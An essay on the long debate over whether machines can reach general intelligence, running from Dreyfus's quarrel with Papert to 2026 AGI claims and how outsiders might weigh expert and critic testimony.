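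Papert's main charge was that Dreyfus repeatedly concluded that no procedure could exist because he couldn't think of one. Papert called this the Unthinkable Fallacy. For example, Dreyfus had argued that a computer would take too long to search enormous lists, as though the only way to find a name in a telephone directory were to read every entry. Alphabetical order makes that unnecessary, and programmers had cleverer methods too.

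He also thought Dreyfus held machines to a standard that no real person meets. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person because it can't consider everything that might matter, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. But every human bettor leaves things out too. The argument works only if intelligence means taking account of infinitely many facts, and by that definition people aren't intelligent either.

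Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to an intelligent robot: Turing barriers, which are limits on what any finite machine can do; theory barriers, which are gaps in what researchers know; and shortages of money and of talented people. He accused Dreyfus of mistaking the failures of small, cheap experiments for a Turing barrier, and asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. That was a good question, since much of the ability of today's models comes from their size.

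Papert was less perceptive about what would run on those larger computers. He described as extremists the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or "merely unintelligible". This is a fair description of a modern neural network, which starts with random numbers, adjusts them in training, and ends up mostly unreadable to its makers. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published a book on the limits of the Perceptron that, in Chauvet's account, ended that line of research. It revived in the 1980s.

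The best-known episode in the quarrel had taken place long before, in 1967, when Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus described himself as a "rank amateur". *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, reports that the program had drawn one game and lost four in its first tournament, which gave it a rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player. A computing newsletter printed the moves alongside Dreyfus's words, "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and another bulletin ran a headline ending "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus".

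Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and he was right about that sentence. In the paper, it begins with "Still" and adds that Simon's deadline was only two years away. Other people had turned it into a prediction. A 1966 New Yorker item, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*, summed up Dreyfus's view of Simon's four predictions as "computers can't, and won't". A writer for the anthropology blog CASTAC later wrote that Dreyfus believed a computer could not beat even a child, which looks like a garbled version of the story about the ten-year-old.

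But his protest omits his argument, elsewhere in the same paper, that attempts to refine a chess program would run into a limit "of principle rather than simply of practice". He never wrote there that a computer couldn't beat an amateur, but he gave reasons to expect that digital computers would never play chess really well without human help.

Papert saw that Dreyfus had a problem either way. If Dreyfus admitted that Mac Hack was a significant advance, then his reasons for thinking the limit was near were unreliable. If he denied it, then the limit he had called "near" was beyond the ability of most chess players.

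### Why nobody would eat lunch with him

Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but thought the others were behaving childishly, and made a point of eating with him in public. Simon called Dreyfus's paper "garbage" and resented that it carried RAND's name. Edward Feigenbaum, another prominent researcher, compared the philosophy Dreyfus relied on to cotton candy.

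Dreyfus had not been polite either. He wrote that Newell and Simon "kept silent" while their chess program was losing, and that researchers who remained optimistic were close to deluding themselves. He also presented some of his evidence unfairly. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as claiming that chess machines could match textbook moves into the middle game. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had omitted the next sentence, in which Wiener said that the machines "commit absurdities" when they go wrong. Pamela McCorduck, the historian who complained about the AI effect, thought Dreyfus's scorn had driven away the people he might have taught something.

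Researchers were also unlikely to read critics generously when a critic's conclusions could lead to funding cuts or close their laboratories. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how funders sharply cut support for AI research in the United States after a critical report in 1966, and in Britain after another in 1973.

The story of the lunches has become popular again. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, describe teachers, journalists and artists sharing it as proof that someone saw through AI sixty years ago and suffered for it. Both write about education and admire Papert, so they are not neutral, but they sensibly distinguish Dreyfus's argument from the story of his martyrdom. Shunning him was unkind and probably made the field slower to learn from him, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

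### What he turned out to be right about

By the early 1990s, most AI researchers had stopped assuming that thinking consists of following explicit rules. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already granted in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that the history of AI told by Dreyfus and his brother was "approximately correct as far as it goes". Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field, later wrote that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved accurate and perceptive. McCorduck agreed that researchers had come to share parts of his view, but thought they had got there by working on hard problems and owed him nothing. Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over".

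Hubert Dreyfus's claim had narrowed over time, so whether he won depends on which version he was defending. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of AI, one using logic to manipulate symbols and the other using statistics to imitate networks of neurons, and they were more sympathetic to the second. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus gave a lecture called *Why Symbolic AI Failed*. If his target had always been symbolic AI, he was largely right, since nobody has written down enough rules to translate a novel or recognise a face.

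But the limit he set in 1965 applied to all digital computers, including those that run neural networks. He was wrong about that limit, because neural networks translate natural languages and recognise distorted patterns, two of the tasks in his table that he thought completely out of reach.

In Dreyfus's defence, he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon in the same paper. Shannon thought such tasks might need a computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That description fits a trained network quite well, because no single number in it has a simple function the way a line of an ordinary program does. Dreyfus took Shannon to mean new hardware, but the solution turned out to be a different kind of program, running on a much faster version of the kind of computer that already existed.

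### How practitioners answer today

AI researchers today respond to denials of AGI in several ways, and nobody has counted which is most common. Some treat the denial as a superstition. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart that nearly everybody's understanding of the mind is about as wrong as the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Hinton was talking about whether AI has experiences, and there is no evidence on that question comparable to fossils and radioactive dating. His comparison fits doubters who rely on an unexamined picture of a mind inside the body, but it is unfair to someone like Searle, who thought the brain was a machine.

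Others reply that the brain already shows AGI is possible. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, told graduates at the University of Toronto in June 2025 that AI will one day do everything people can do because "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same. Guerzhoy's argument from evolution, published in 2026, is similar but more careful. Sutskever's argument is a good answer to the claim that no machine of any design could be intelligent, at least for people who accept that the brain does the thinking. But it does not answer Dreyfus, who wrote in a 1967 paper that Papert quotes that it was obvious to common sense that the brain was an information-processing device that produced intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus denied that a digital computer could do the same, and calling the brain a computer assumes he was wrong.

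Pointing to results is the simplest reply and often the best. It refutes critics who named a task they said machines couldn't do, as Dreyfus did with translation, but not those who named no task or who think the machine does the task without understanding it.

A few practitioners argue patiently, as Steven Byrnes did in his exchange with Yarrow Bouchard in October 2025. This takes much longer than making a joke, and there is little reward for it.

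Some practitioners agree with the doubters, at least in part. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, argued again this year that AGI is impossible. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that only biological beings can be conscious, yet his division is trying to build AI that outperforms people. He accepts that a machine could do all the mental work people do but denies that it would feel anything. Many outsiders seem to believe the same.

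### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model qualified.

Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had made a claim about AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was speaking for himself.

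When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The agreement once contained a clause triggered by reaching AGI, but the companies have replaced it with fixed dates. Declaring AGI therefore has much smaller consequences for OpenAI than it might once have had, and is also much less informative.

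Five days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. A TechRadar columnist remarked in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* that Huang had been wrong before and seemed to be trying to sell the next generation of processors.

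Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for decades, responded within hours of the launch. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but not proof of AGI. Astra had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99% when the testers connected it through different software. It did so partly by writing compact symbolic descriptions of each environment. Marcus felt vindicated, because he has long argued, "often to exceptional hostility", that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He expected Astra to do worse on open-ended real-world tasks, and he complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts an early look at the model but not skeptics.

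His reaction shows that a skeptic about present methods can be pleased by progress. It is less clear whether this progress vindicates him, because he wanted developers to build symbols into the design, whereas Astra seems to have begun writing them down as notes, much as a person would.

Australian specialists also disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The figures in Huxiu's article support their view. Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. An AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. September's announcements look premature by the standard of a well-educated adult.

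The Huxiu article also argues that AGI can't have arrived because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had. That doesn't follow, because a machine could meet one definition of AGI and fail another. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI by economic value, and Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns. The AI effect also makes it likely that some people would go on denying AGI after a machine met their original definition.

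### The critics' complaints

Some critics think debating whether AGI has arrived already concedes too much. Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She says it has been a marketing term since its first use, in a 1955 funding proposal by McCarthy and three colleagues. They proposed to study several loosely related problems, and they described the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as only a "conjecture". Today, she writes, people use the same name for programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. Giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything.

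She is right that one program's success at Go is not evidence of another program's ability to translate, and careless reporting often conflates the two. The point applies less to the newest systems, because one model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. A word can also begin as marketing and later acquire a usable definition. If it still lacks one, that is as much a problem for people who say AI will never match humans as for people who say it soon will.

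Bender goes further and objects to the word "intelligence" itself. She considers it an ill-defined idea with roots in race science, which tried to rank people by a single number. But AGI doesn't require such a number. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, score ten abilities separately, and readers can use those scores without the total.

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, makes a different complaint in a paper with Iris van Rooij and others. Besides presenting a theorem that learning to behave like a person is intractable, they argue that treating today's AI systems as minds distorts the study of human minds. They want to keep AI as a source of theories about thinking but drop the idea that engineers are about to build a machine that thinks. Guest and van Rooij accept that thinking may be computation, and their objection is a scientific one that doesn't rely on souls or mystery.

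In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) writes that online attacks on the work and character of Guest, van Rooij, Bender and Timnit Gebru increased around the time of Astra's release, and that many were misogynistic. He thinks AI's supporters now treat people who merely ask for evidence as heretics. It is plausible that the attacks happened, and Monroe directs readers to the women's social media accounts for examples. But he offers no evidence for his claim that companies "surely" orchestrated some of them, and he doesn't count the attacks, so he can't show how much they increased.

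The way critics are treated today resembles how Dreyfus was treated, but his colleagues avoided him at lunch, whereas thousands of strangers can now abuse a critic. Some of those strangers have probably never built an AI system, so it would be unfair to attribute all of this abuse to AI researchers.

The dispute between Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander has been more courteous. This autumn Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and wrote a long essay instead. The essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), attacks the forecast's scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one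 in five and one in three.

Pinker has defended the computational theory of mind for decades, though people sometimes list him among those who think AGI is impossible. A person can think that the brain computes and that machines might do whatever it does, yet still consider a robot apocalypse far-fetched. Neither Pinker nor Alexander builds AI. Alexander is a psychiatrist, so in this dispute Pinker, the skeptic, is the one with professional expertise on the mind.

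### Doubt among the researchers themselves

AI researchers have not always been the ones who believed AGI was possible. According to Huxiu, by about 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and a small group of researchers wanted a name for the field's original ambition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Several years later, the group learned that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997 without anyone noticing.

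Most AI researchers once wanted nothing to do with AGI. Legg recalled in 2020 that talking about it in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders still got a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. So for years, members of the public who thought human-level AI was a fantasy agreed with many experts. The term "AGI" has since moved from technical papers into company announcements, and Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has shifted along the way.

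Doubt remained common even after chatbots became famous. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That figure, which opponents of AGI often quote, concerns present methods. A researcher who expects a new idea to produce AGI in ten years would have answered the same way as one who expects AGI never to arrive. The survey also predates the recent proofs and every model mentioned in this section. Those proofs don't clearly refute the majority's view, because AI companies have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, and people can disagree about whether that still counts as scaling up.

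The closest newer evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, in which the median expert thought a demanding version of AGI would probably arrive this century. Together, the two surveys suggest that the profession mostly expects AGI eventually but has had serious doubts about how to achieve it. This view is very different from Brockman's, and even more different from the belief that machines can never achieve AGI.

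### When to take a practitioner's word for it

An outsider who can't follow the technical arguments has to decide whom to trust. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that novices compare rival experts by how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and their track records.

Practitioners deserve a good deal of deference on what AI systems can do now, because they use the systems all day, their mistakes show up quickly, and outsiders can check many of their claims. Dreyfus, for example, made errors about how programs searched lists that a week with a programmer would have corrected.

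AI researchers' forecasts deserve less trust, because a researcher may wait ten years to learn that a prediction was wrong, as Simon did, and so has little chance to improve with practice. Agreement among researchers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same papers and listen to one another. People who think AGI is impossible are presumably less likely to spend a career trying to build it, so some of the researchers may have agreed before they learned anything about AI.

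The speaker's interests also affect how much a claim about AGI should change your estimate. In a made-up example, you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is an AGI. The president of the company that made it would announce that it was one 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his announcement should raise your estimate only to about 27%. A well-known skeptic would admit it half the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. Starting again from 20%, your estimate should rise to about 71% if he admits it, but fall only to about 12% if he denies it, because you expected him to deny it anyway.

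Critics have interests, as developers do. Marcus has a theory to defend, so his praise for Astra is better evidence of a real advance than Brockman's, and his refusal to call it AGI is weak evidence that it isn't. Dreyfus admitted that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing" to philosophers of his own school. An academic who says in a survey that scaling won't work may hope that funders will pay for other approaches.

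Whether any machine could think as people do depends partly on physics and computation, and partly on what thinking is. Knowing how to train a neural network helps with the first part but hardly at all with the second, on which AI practitioners have no more authority than philosophers or neuroscientists. These experts disagree among themselves, so outsiders have no settled opinion to defer to. Hinton and Suleyman both know very well how AI systems work, but Hinton thinks the systems already have experiences and Suleyman thinks they never will.
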